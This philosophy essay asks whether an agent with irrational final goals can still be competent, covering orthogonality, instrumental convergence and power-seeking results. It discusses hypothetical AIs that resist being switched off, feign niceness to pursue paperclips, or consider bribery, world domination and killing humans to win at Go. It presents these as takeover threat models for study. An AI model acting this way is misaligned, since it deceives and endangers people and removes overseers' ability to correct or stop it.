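# Can an agent with irrational goals still be powerful?

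## Two meanings of "irrational" and the inference in question

Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about whether a person's ultimate aims can be irrational, or only the way the person pursues them. Some hold that certain aims are irrational in themselves, such as making paperclips for their own sake or preferring agony to a mild ache because of the day of the week. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have also taken up this dispute from the theory of practical reason, because an AI system might end up with such aims. If an agent with irrational aims must also be a poor planner, then AI systems with the strangest aims would be among the least dangerous.

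An agent, in this discussion, is anything that pursues goals, whether a person, a company or a machine. Its final goals are the things it pursues for their own sake. Its instrumental goals are the things it pursues because they help towards a final goal, as a traveller wants a train ticket in order to see a friend. An arbitrary goal is a final goal that no good reason supports, according to those who think that goals can be judged by reasons at all. In these terms, the thought that irrational aims make an agent harmless becomes a short argument about an agent A and a final goal G:

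1. Reason condemns G.
2. A has G as a final goal.
3. So A is irrational.
4. Irrational agents plan badly.
5. So A is weak.

Each step has some appeal on its own, but "irrational" can change its meaning between steps 3 and 4. The opening steps establish only that A has a goal it ought not to have. Step 4 brings to mind people who contradict themselves, ignore evidence, or fail to do the obvious thing to get what they want. If the meaning has changed, the conclusion does not follow.

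### Coherence and good reasons

An agent can be structurally or substantively irrational, and two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) show the difference. A man intends to shop for groceries today and believes that to do so he must get on his bike now, yet he does not intend to get on his bike. He is structurally irrational because his own attitudes clash, which an onlooker can see without knowing whether he has any good reason to go shopping. The current use of this term goes back to Scanlon's *Structural Irrationality* (2007). A woman who bets her life savings on a horse race is substantively irrational. She may love the thrill above everything, know that the odds are long, and place the bet very efficiently, but people who call her irrational usually mean that she had strong reasons not to bet.

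Structural rationality is coherence among one's own beliefs, preferences and intentions, whatever their content. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons one has, including reasons for and against one's final goals. The reasons one has depend on one's evidence. Suppose someone orders a gin and tonic and gets a glass of petrol that looks and smells exactly like one. Drinking it is a terrible choice but not an irrational one, because they have no evidence that it is petrol.

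Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, describe a person with both faults. Talia intends to count the blades of grass in her garden. Counting gives her no great pleasure, serves no other purpose and uses up time she could spend better, so it is natural to call the intention irrational. She also knows that she cannot finish the count unless she keeps track of how many blades she has counted, and she can't be bothered to keep track. This second mistake is of a different kind. Talia has no good reason to keep track, because the project is worthless, but she intends an end without intending what she knows it requires. If she had kept a careful tally, she would have made only the first mistake, and she would probably have ended up with an accurate number.

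Some philosophers deny that there are two kinds of irrationality. John Broome accepts that people have better and worse reasons, but he counts only incoherence as irrational, not a failure to respond to those reasons. Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord explain incoherence in terms of reasons. On Kiesewetter's version, a set of attitudes is incoherent when a person's reasons could not support all of them together in any situation. Ralph Wedgwood argues that coherence and responding to reasons are ultimately the same thing. Way (2022), in a review of Worsnip's *Fitting Things Together*, suggests that the incoherence of some attitudes is itself a reason not to hold them together, which would make all rationality a matter of responding to reasons.

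These accounts give the inference little support. If Broome is right, a coherent agent with a terrible goal is not irrational, and the argument fails at step 3. On Kiesewetter's account, incoherence is a more serious criticism than ordinary failure to respond to reasons, so an agent can deserve only the lesser criticism. An agent could likewise respond perfectly to Way's reasons of coherence and ignore every reason against its goal. Wedgwood's view looks more promising, since a bad goal might then count as a kind of incoherence, but this requires a very broad notion of coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a baseball fan who believes that the Orioles will win today because she honestly overrates her evidence. She has made a mistake, but her attitudes don't conflict with one another. Only the narrower kind of incoherence, like the shopper's, makes an agent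 undermine its own efforts.

### Whether reason can condemn a goal at all

The classic denial comes from David Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he argued that only things that represent something else, as beliefs represent the world, can be true or false. A passion, he thought, represents nothing. Anger is a state a person is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, so it cannot disagree with the facts. Hume concluded that it is not "contrary to reason" for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, or to accept his own ruin to spare a total stranger the slightest discomfort.

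Hume allowed that a passion can be called unreasonable in two senses. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or a person acting on it may misjudge causes and effects and so choose means that will not produce the end. Even in these cases, he added, it is strictly the judgment that is unreasonable, not the passion.

Parfit (1984) replied in *Reasons and Persons* that there are reasons for acting as well as for believing, and that a desire may be irrational because it gives its owner no reason to act. His standard example is a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference. This man cares greatly, and equally, about his pains and pleasures on every future day except Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds what happens to him in the normal way. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday.

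Parfit took care to rule out the faults that Hume recognised. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he himself will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar. No further belief explains why he prefers the agony. He prefers it simply because it will fall on a Tuesday, and that, Parfit wrote, "is no reason". The example may seem bizarre, but it can be compared with the very common habit of caring less about a pain because it is further off. In *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (Parfit 1995), he made that comparison again and said that the Tuesday attitude differs mainly in being more obviously arbitrary. Later writers have described versions of the man whose indifference harms him to very different degrees, and Nick Bostrom has brought the example into the debate about AI.

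Parfit admitted that he was stretching "irrational" to mean "open to rational criticism", which is a matter of degree. He applied the word both to the Tuesday man and to anyone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Such circular preferences are a textbook case of incoherence, whereas the Tuesday man's fault, as Parfit described it, lies in what he cares about. A reader who sees the same word used for both could easily infer that whatever goes wrong with circular preferences must also go wrong with the Tuesday man.

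Parfit also thought that few actual desires are irrational in this way. He defended a wish for parsley on the moon, an example he borrowed from Thomas Nagel, and called it an excellent whim. So step 1 of the inference needs an argument for each goal, and a goal's strangeness is not enough. But we can suppose that Parfit is right in principle and that some final goals are irrational, including making paperclips for their own sake. If Hume is right instead, the inference fails immediately and needs no further examination.

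### Wicked ends and coherent means

Moral philosophers have debated the closely related question of whether an immoral person must be irrational. In *Immorality and Irrationality*, Worsnip defends what he calls a moderate answer, that gross immorality involves substantive irrationality but need not involve structural irrationality. He counts an action as grossly immoral when the moral considerations against it outweigh everything in its favour. He sets aside people who, through no fault of their own, do not know what morality requires.

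One of his examples is Villanelle, an assassin in a television series. She intends to kill Eve in the most violent way possible, and she believes that means using a cleaver. If she then failed to intend to use a cleaver, she would be irrational in the plain sense of not following through on her own end. It does not follow that she has good reason to use one. Her attitudes cohere even though her end is vile, and that coherence makes her more dangerous to Eve.

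Worsnip also finds this shift in meaning in two famous arguments. Philippa Foot wrote in 1972 that a man who rejects morality "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". She said that irrational actions are those in which a man defeats his own purposes, and that immorality need not do that. She concluded that moral requirements do not necessarily give everyone a reason to comply. Worsnip answers that Foot had shown only that the villain may not be structurally irrational, whereas a person who ignores a reason is irrational only in the substantive sense. He finds the same mistake in Bernard Williams, who thought it "bluff" to accuse a cruel or selfish man of irrationality. Foot and Williams began with the villain's coherence and came to doubt the reasons against villainy. The inference about A begins with the reasons against a goal and comes to doubt its holder's coherence, but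 it also confuses the two senses of "irrational".

Philosophers in the Kantian tradition have tried to close this gap by arguing that immorality is itself a form of incoherence. In Julia Markovits's version, it is incoherent to value a means without valuing the more basic end that it serves. A person who values flossing must therefore value healthy teeth, and so avoiding pain, and so herself, and finally humanity in general. Since every agent values something, any agent who does not value humanity must value some means without valuing the end it serves. If this argument worked, a goal that tramples on humanity would be structurally irrational as well as wrong, and steps 3 and 4 might use "irrational" in the same sense.

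Worsnip replies that a charge of incoherence should not depend on any view about which reasons are good. Two people who disagree completely about taxation can still agree that nobody should believe both that all taxes are illegitimate and that sales taxes are legitimate. But flossing without caring about healthy teeth looks odd only to someone who already thinks that healthy teeth are the one good reason to floss. A person who valued flossing for its own sake would be mistaken about her reasons but still coherent. This reply seems right. It is also hard to infer weakness from Markovits's argument, because even if the flosser has broken a requirement of reason by not valuing humanity, that failure does not make her worse at flossing.

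### Competence and power as descriptions

Instrumental competence is skill at predicting, planning and finding effective means. Power is the ability to bring about the outcomes one aims at, despite obstacles and other agents. Both terms are descriptive, so applying them to an agent does not praise it. We judge a burglar's competence by how often he gets in and how often the police catch him, regardless of whether burglary is wrong. We can judge an agent with an absurd goal in the same way.

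Competence also requires more than coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a woman who wants a gin and tonic, mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, and intends to mix it with tonic. Her intentions and beliefs cohere, but she will not get her drink. The same entry describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that he can do it by pressing a certain button. When he forms the intention to press it, his attitudes cohere, though on the view that reasons depend on what is actually valuable, he still ought not to form it. He needs very little competence to be extremely powerful, because most of his power comes from his access to the button. Bad planning therefore does not guarantee weakness, though a bad planner will usually lose a long contest with capable opponents.

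Substantive irrationality sometimes damages competence. Fogal and Worsnip imagine two brothers, Tom and Tim, who both believe, against all their evidence, that they are Superman and that Superman can fly. Tom also believes that he himself cannot fly, so his beliefs are inconsistent. Tim believes that he can. Tim is more coherent than Tom, but he is in more danger because he might try to fly. Anyone who believes against the evidence will misjudge what causes what, and will plan less effectively as a result.

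So step 4 is plausible for agents whose attitudes clash and for agents whose beliefs go against their evidence. Hume's two exceptions also concern mistaken beliefs. But the inference fails as it stands, because a final goal that reason condemns is neither a clash of attitudes nor a false belief. The distinction between structural and substantive rationality is not quite enough to show this, because we must also separate two kinds of substantive error: errors about the world and errors about what to want. Parfit's Tuesday man is wrong only about what to want.

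### Four claims that could repair the inference

A bad argument can have a true conclusion. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed the orthogonality thesis, on which how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. Someone who rejects that picture needs a claim that leads from having G to being weak without relying on the double meaning of "irrational". There are four main candidates:

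1. A would drop G. An agent able enough to be powerful would also be able to see that reason condemns G, and once it saw this it would stop pursuing G.
2. A would not be an agent. A being counts as having goals only if at least some of what it pursues makes sense as worth pursuing, so a thing with wholly arbitrary goals has no real goals and makes no real plans.
3. G itself weakens A. The content of G leads A into costly choices, or sets the plans A makes on one day against those it makes on another, however skilfully A carries them out.
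4. The defect behind G spreads. Whatever left A with G, such as an injury or a fault in its upbringing or training, also harms A's ability to predict, plan and deal with others.

The claims differ in what they would prove. Even if a capable agent would drop G, A might do great harm before it became capable enough to do so. Even if A would not count as an agent, it might behave exactly like a dangerous one. How far G weakens A depends on which goal G is and how often it interferes with what else A does. Someone who plans badly only for Tuesdays can still plan well for the other six days. The claim that the defect spreads is about causes, so it could be true of humans but false of machines, which may acquire their goals and skills in quite different ways.

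## The case that a verdict on goals says nothing about competence

All four claims conflict with the simple view that we can establish that an agent ought not to want what it wants and still know nothing about how well it plans. Bostrom defended this view in *The Superintelligent Will*, and much of his defence depends on his choice to write about "intelligence" instead of "rationality". He avoided "rationality" because some philosophers build more into it than he wanted, including a sensitivity to good reasons. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is the same thing as instrumental competence.

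Bostrom's test case was Parfit's man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom took no position on whether this attitude is irrational, because he needed only the weaker point that it is not necessarily unintelligent. The man could have "impeccable instrumental rationality" and still lack some responsiveness to objective reasons that a fully rational person would have. He could compare surgeons, find the cheapest clinic and book a painful operation for a Tuesday months ahead without making a mistake.

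Bostrom also had a practical reason for the choice. To work out what different systems would do, we need to know how well they plan. Whether their behaviour is prudent or morally justifiable is a separate question. He allowed that this question can matter for other purposes, but warned that it should not lead us to overlook systems that "fail to satisfy substantial normative criteria" but are still very powerful.

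Bostrom qualified the orthogonality thesis. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory to hold a complex goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. He thought these were minor exceptions, though other goals may weaken the agents that hold them in less obvious ways.

### Routes that do not need Hume

The orthogonality thesis draws support from Hume's doctrine that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If Hume was right, an agent could gain true beliefs about what is good without any change in its motives. This would answer the objection that enough intelligence brings such beliefs, and that the beliefs bring matching motives. The doctrine is separate from Hume's remark about the scratched finger, which concerns whether reason can criticise a passion.

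Many philosophers reject the doctrine, so Bostrom described several ways his thesis could be true without it. Even if beliefs about what is good can motivate by themselves, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming such beliefs. Engineers might also build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire, although it still steers events towards some result. Bostrom said the thesis could also be true if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, because an agent could plan perfectly and still lack whatever faculty full understanding requires.

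*Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, criticizes these routes. It argues that if moral beliefs motivate at all, they probably motivate very strongly, since a moral belief is supposed to give its holder a decisive reason to act. This objection is weak, because Bostrom needs only one possible agent whose other desires are stronger, and plenty of people do things they believe to be wrong. The post's objection to the alien system is stronger. Bostrom said that this route works if someone could build such a system to pursue any given final goal, which is more or less the thesis he was defending.

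The post also calls the move from rationality to intelligence a "dubious definitional game". It argues that Parfit's example, if it works at all, works because people with great skill at prediction and planning could not stay indifferent to their future Tuesdays. Parfit himself claimed only that the attitude is open to rational criticism. Still, the complaint is partly right, because we can't learn whether an agent with great planning skill would keep a bad goal by calling that skill "intelligence". We have to look at what planning involves.

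### Efficiency instead of intelligence

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, which defends a narrower version of Bostrom's thesis, Armstrong thought that even "intelligence" has too many connotations. He suggested that "efficiency" would be a better word, meaning the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources, but he kept the established term and used the two as synonyms. An agent is intelligent in this sense if it can achieve its goals in general situations, whether or not its inner workings fit anyone's theory of intelligence.

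Replacing "irrational" with "inefficient" makes it easier to see the fault in the inference about agent A and its goal G. The premise that inefficient agents plan badly is close to a truism, but nothing supports the step from having a goal condemned as irrational to being inefficient, and few readers would accept it.

Armstrong pointed out that nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to block detonation simply because people will die, and he asked whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different. Engineers could improve a missile's guidance for decades, and each improvement would bring it closer to its target, but none would by itself make it avoid that target.

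Armstrong admitted that the orthogonality thesis is false taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of being much less efficient. Others are too complicated to use, such as a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that the agent needs twenty years to consult. He set both kinds aside and defended the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. He concentrated on high intelligence because it is always possible to make an agent stupider.

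### A planner built from factual questions

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a website for AI safety researchers, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described how an agent with an arbitrary goal could work. He began by supposing that aliens credibly offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made. We would have to work out how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and how to find a policy that produces many. Neither task would pose any special intellectual difficulty. We would also keep eating, because we would see that starving people make few paperclips.

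A machine could answer the same two questions and act on the answers without being paid. It would need a model that predicts how many paperclips each course of action would produce, a way to search through possible plans, and a way to carry out the plan that would produce the most, using whatever it can move or send. Yudkowsky argues that both questions are purely factual, so the machine can answer them without judging whether paperclips are worth making, just as we can find out whether the sun is shining without deciding whether we should go outside.

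Decision theorists have a standard rule for such a planner. For each available plan *a*, it calculates the plan's expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The agent then carries out the plan with the highest total. This total is a sum over every possible outcome *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the agent follows plan *a*, and U(*o*) is the outcome's utility, a measure of how well it satisfies the agent's goal. For a paperclip maker, U could be the number of paperclips.

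This rule has no term for whether a goal is worth pursuing. The probabilities describe the world, and the utilities represent the agent's goals. To make the paperclip planner provide hospital beds instead, an engineer would replace U and could leave the predictive model and the search procedure unchanged. Armstrong observed that the orthogonality thesis is trivially true for agents built this way. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, likewise noted that maximising expected utility is compatible with any ranking of outcomes. It is an assumption about how an agent chooses means, and it leaves the agent's final goals open.

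Yudkowsky argued that an agent that wants only to make paperclips would study electromagnetism even if it had no curiosity, because some physics would help it make them. Anyone who worries that so narrow an agent would overlook physics has already seen that physics is useful for this goal, and an agent at least as good at judging policies would see it too. It could also pretend to be nice if that helped it make paperclips.

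Yudkowsky distinguished a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that some possible agent pursues paperclips effectively. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything, and that it could work out how to make paperclips for their own sake at least as well as we could for pay. He said the strong form would be false if an agent could go on wanting paperclips only because some defect kept it from realising how pointless they are, and if that defect also limited its intelligence. A paid paperclip maker would then have an advantage, because it could admit that paperclips are pointless and keep working for the money.

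This is a real gap in the argument from the aliens, since we would be making paperclips to gain wealth and not as a final goal. Yudkowsky tried to close it by pointing to formulas researchers have written for agents that use enormous amounts of computation, including agents that can reflect on and rewrite themselves. Every formula leaves the utility function open. A critic who maintains that only benevolent agents can be highly capable would have to claim that engineers can make these designs fast enough to run when the goal is good but not when the goal is paperclips. Nothing known about the designs suggests such a difference. Other critics hold that a planner that really understood suffering could not remain indifferent to it, and that objection is about whether understanding changes goals.

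### Two plans and four goals

The planner's rule also shows which features of a goal do affect behaviour. Suppose an agent can choose between two plans. Plan A yields 10 units of resources for certain. Under plan B, the agent gathers resources first, and ends up with 100 units with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. One unit is enough for one paperclip or one hospital bed.

Suppose plan A yields 10 units for certain, while plan B yields 100 units with probability 0.8 and otherwise none. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible picks plan B, because it expects 0.8 × 100 = 80 paperclips from B and only 10 from A. An agent that wants as many hospital beds as possible makes the same calculation and the same choice. An agent that wants five paperclips and has no use for more gets a utility of 1 from five or more and 0 from fewer. It picks plan A, which has an expected utility of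 1, over plan B, which has 0.8. The calculation for an agent that wants five hospital beds is identical.

| Final goal | Expected utility of plan A | Expected utility of plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | 10 | 80 | B |
| As many hospital beds as possible | 10 | 80 | B |
| Five paperclips | 1 | 0.8 | A |
| Five hospital beds | 1 | 0.8 | A |

So whether the agent goes after resources depends on the structure of its goal, not on the goal's merit. The two maximisers would choose B even if its chance of success were only 11 per cent, while the agents that need five units would turn it down at 99 per cent. An upper limit on the goal isn't enough to stop an agent from seeking more resources. An agent that needs exactly 50 units gets nothing useful from plan A, so it gambles on B.

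A modest goal is also less reassuring than the table suggests, because the example assumes that the agent knows when it has succeeded. Bostrom considered an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that each met the specification. Each check would add less than the one before. But if the agent is 99 per cent sure of its paperclips and an inspection with no drawbacks would make it 99.9 per cent sure, inspecting has the higher expected utility. The agent will keep acquiring resources unless doing so has a drawback or it has something better to do.

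### Why many goals favour the same means

Bostrom generalised this pattern into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some instrumental goals would help an agent towards almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples were staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources. An agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi has a use for more computers, and in many situations it also has a reason to remove anyone who might switch it off. Bostrom added that acquiring resources is not always worthwhile. An agent with poor technology, or one whose rivals have already taken everything within reach, may do better not to try.

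*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a small example that shows why the content of the goal matters so little. Suppose that in the video game Pac-Man, going left means death by a ghost, while going right lets the player reach either an apple or a cherry. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. The ghost has the highest utility in two of them, and one of the fruits does in the other four. Most of these goals therefore favour staying alive, because going right leads to two of the three outcomes.

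Turner and Tadepalli proved that a similar count holds for many decision procedures that do not maximise anything, as long as changing a procedure's settings can redirect its choices from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. The result does not cover a procedure that heads for the ghost whatever its settings. In the count, an apple, a cherry and a violent death are interchangeable labels, so the result does not depend on any judgement about which of them is worth having.

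Tarsney examined the same idea in a more general setting. He counted an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one option leaves open everything another does and more, an agent with a randomly generated goal is more likely to choose the wider option. If the wider option expands the agent's range in every direction, practically any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it.

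In real choices, each option usually closes off something that the other leaves open. Tarsney proved that in such cases no measure of power can predict the choice of every randomly generated agent. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 1 in 4, leaving each of the rest at 1 in 12. An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster prefers the first option, because ruling out the disaster guarantees a satisfactory result, while the second option gives at best an 11 in 12 chance of one. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second option, which raises the chance of that outcome to 1 in 4, compared with 1 in 9 under the first. Here too, the agent's choice depends on the shape of its goal, not on which particular outcome it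 wants or wants to avoid.

For this reason, Tarsney thought instrumental convergence might be fairly uninformative about agents in a crowded world like ours, where grabbing power is risky and rules out other good things. It is more informative about an agent with a good chance of near-total control, because such control is useful for almost every goal.

### A measure of intelligence with no term for merit

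The planner's rule describes how one agent with one goal makes its choices. To compare the competence of agents in general, we need a measure that covers many tasks, and Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed one in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and other experts and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this phrase into a formula.

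In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the agent's situation is. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins and earns a reward when it guesses correctly. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a few rounds and changes its guess.

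An agent's universal intelligence is its average performance over all such environments, with simple ones counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter capped at 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so ten extra bits cut it to about a thousandth. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards stay within the cap.

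The measure ranks simple agents much as one would expect. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all others. A basic learning program that remembers which actions brought rewards scores higher, and an agent that looks two steps ahead scores higher still. Legg and Hutter showed why with the example of a playground slide. Resting at the bottom brings a small immediate reward, while climbing brings no reward until the much larger one on the way down. Choosing to climb takes the same kind of foresight as choosing plan B.

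Legg and Hutter's formula has terms for how much reward an agent collects and how complex its environment is, but none for what the rewards represent. If each ride down the slide stood for a patient poisoned rather than a patient cured, the symbols passing between agent and environment would be the same, and so would the agent's score. Legg and Hutter were likewise interested in consciousness and understanding only so far as they affect performance, because what mattered to them was "how well something works".

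This neutrality is useful, but the measure does not quite describe an agent with a fixed, peculiar goal. In Legg and Hutter's set-up, the agent always wants reward, and the environment determines what earns it. A high score therefore shows that an agent could serve almost any goal. An agent that made paperclips regardless of its rewards would score poorly, however good it was at making them. Legg and Hutter granted that a more accurate model would include a separate goal system, which reads the state of the world and issues the rewards. Armstrong's argument uses this kind of arrangement. If a paperclip counter controls the reward signal, any agent that is good at earning reward becomes good at making paperclips.

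The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every environment it might be in and every future it might face. No computer could run it, because no program can calculate K exactly. Armstrong therefore asked us to imagine that a being with AIXI's unlimited resources and some goal G tries to design a machine that could exist in our world and would achieve G as effectively as possible. Anyone who denies that an efficient agent with goal G could exist must say that this designer would fail. They must also say that a human society would fail, even with a million years, huge resources and a powerful incentive, and that no training or evolution could produce such an agent.

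Armstrong found these denials extraordinary, and they seem hard to believe. His argument has a small gap, since the designer might find that the best paperclip maker is a machine that has a different goal and makes paperclips while pursuing it. But such a machine would hardly reassure anyone who expected agents with absurd goals to be harmless.

### Possible agents and likely agents

These arguments show that a highly competent agent can have an irrational goal, but not that anyone will build such an agent or that such agents would be common. Bostrom said in a footnote that his thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that it may be very hard in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal. Armstrong did not claim to have proved the thesis for agents that people could build, though he thought his arguments made it more probable. He noted that real designers will use particular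 methods with particular aims, and will probably concentrate on a narrow range of goals. For them the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not by itself produce good goals.

Even if intelligence and goals can be combined freely, how intelligent an agent is may still be evidence about what it probably wants. The word "orthogonal" can obscure this, because in statistics it can mean that two quantities vary independently. Height and occupation can also be combined freely, and a jockey could be seven feet tall, but the best guess is still that a jockey is short. Bostrom expected some combinations of intelligence and goals to be easier to produce than others. He thought it simpler to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values. That prediction about engineering needs its own evidence, including tests on actual AI systems.

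The results about randomly generated goals have the same limit. If a goal were drawn at random, the counting arguments would make the pursuit of power fairly likely. But Tarsney said he had given no reason to think that real AI systems will get their goals in anything like this way. He left open the possibility that their goals might predictably leave them uninterested in power, or might be close enough to human values for their power to be harmless.

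Some recent critics attack the separation of goals from intelligence more directly. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that classical decision theory assumes from the start that an agent's knowledge is independent of its values. In living things the two developed together, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the planner's formula as a description of real minds, since the formula separates probabilities from utilities only because theorists wrote it that way. But if learning follows needs, a paperclip maker would learn a great deal about wire and very little about poetry, and the values that shaped its intelligence would still be the wrong ones.

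The blog post *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that strange combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and objects only to stronger conclusions drawn from this. It argues that beliefs and values do not separate cleanly, and that some of what we call an agent's values will shift as its thinking improves. It also claims that these values shift in a definite direction, and denies that drives such as self-preservation are merely means to arbitrary ends. If that is right, capable agents with goals like making paperclips may be rare. The agents that took their place would not be weak, though, because surviving and gathering resources make an agent hard to stop.

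One possible agent that plans brilliantly for a worthless end refutes the claim that irrational goals must make an agent incompetent, but not the weaker claim that irrational goals and incompetence usually go together. Someone who makes the weaker claim can accept the planner, the formulas and the thought experiments, and still ask how real agents come to have their goals.

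## The case that a capable agent would give up an arbitrary goal

Some critics of the orthogonality thesis expect capable agents to give up arbitrary goals. They think that a mind able to question everything else would eventually question its own goal, find no reason to pursue it and adopt a better one. They do not claim that wanting paperclips makes an agent bad at planning, and they expect the agent to plan at least as well after changing its goal as it did before.

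If they are right, an irrational goal is still evidence about the agent that holds it. Believing in Father Christmas does not make an adult stupid, but it suggests that he has never thought hard about the belief. Similarly, an agent that went on wanting only paperclips for years would probably have a limited ability to reflect, and perhaps other limits too. Agent A's goal would then again be evidence that A is weak, though not proof.

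The case that a capable agent would give up an arbitrary goal requires the agent to realise that the goal is not worth pursuing and to change what it pursues as a result. One argument that it would do both starts from what we mean by general intelligence. Another starts from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.

### One word in two premises

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) examines the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction. This argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the prediction that people will build a superintelligent AI and lose control of it. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

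People who make the prediction usually picture a mind like ours, only much better. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpassed humans at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Müller and Cannon call this broad ability general intelligence. The orthogonality thesis concerns what they call instrumental intelligence, which is the same as instrumental competence. With the two kinds marked, the argument runs:

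1. AI with superhuman *general* intelligence is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. Any level of *instrumental* intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity.

The conclusion does not follow, because "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, as "irrational" did in the argument about A. This is still a problem although general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, because the second premise covers only the instrumental part. It is like considering a driver's skill, which does not limit where she goes, while leaving out her opinions about where to go.

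Müller and Cannon then look for a single meaning of "intelligence" that would make both premises true. They think the second premise becomes doubtful if both are about general intelligence. Someone whose parents had raised him to count grains of sand could wonder why he was doing it, and stop. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones, so we would expect an intellect far better than ours to be able to do it too.

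If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes the doubtful one. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any human, and they threaten nobody because they don't model anything beyond the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous by working out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure electricity supply. It might even conclude that the safest way to win is to kill everyone. To reach these conclusions, the computer would have to stop treating chess as only a matter of moves on a board and consider the world around it.

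Müller and Cannon call this a change of frame and regard it as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They also mention an adult who lets a small child win at chess because the point of the game is for both to enjoy it.

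These examples don't show that a capable agent would give up its final goal. The general gives up a battle to win the war, which she wanted all along. The adult gives up a game because he cares more about the child's enjoyment than about winning. Both drop an instrumental or lesser goal for something they already cared about, and an agent that wanted only paperclips could likewise give up a badly placed factory to make more paperclips. A stronger example would be a general who decides that the war itself is not worth winning, but we would still need to know what she weighed it against, because that too might be something she already cared about.

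### The thoughts open to a Go program

To make their point more vivid, Müller and Cannon imagine a program called AlphaGo+++, a massively improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. It wants only to win at Go, and it is superintelligent in the instrumental sense. They list thoughts that the standard risk argument expects such a program to have, and others that the argument leaves out. These are some of them:

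| Thoughts the program would have | Thoughts it would not have |
|---|---|
| It could win by bribing its opponent, and could rob a bank to get the money | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery |
| It cannot win if someone turns it off | It is responsible for its actions |
| Dominating the world would improve its chances | Dominating the world might cause suffering and violate people's rights |
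| Killing all humans would improve its chances | Some things are more important than winning at Go |

They ask why a program that can realise everything on the left would stop before it realises "the relevance of reflecting on goals". They see no principle behind the dividing line and call it arbitrary.

A principle of sorts separates the left from the right, since everything on the left bears on whether the program wins. A thorough search for winning plans would find the bribe and the off switch, but the program wouldn't need to settle which kind of victory is more honourable. The search would still turn up something close to the thoughts on the right, because a program that offers bribes had better know that some opponents think bribery dishonourable and will report it. So Müller and Cannon are right that a very capable program would be aware of ethics, though it is less clear whether it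 would come to accept any ethical claims.

### Considering a claim and accepting it

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that a thought is weakly "accessible" to an agent that can consider whether the thought is true, and strongly accessible to one that can also conclude that it is. A superintelligent agent can consider anything that we can, so every thought in the table is weakly accessible to it. But greater intelligence can make a thought no longer strongly accessible. For example, a clever agent is less likely than a foolish one to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

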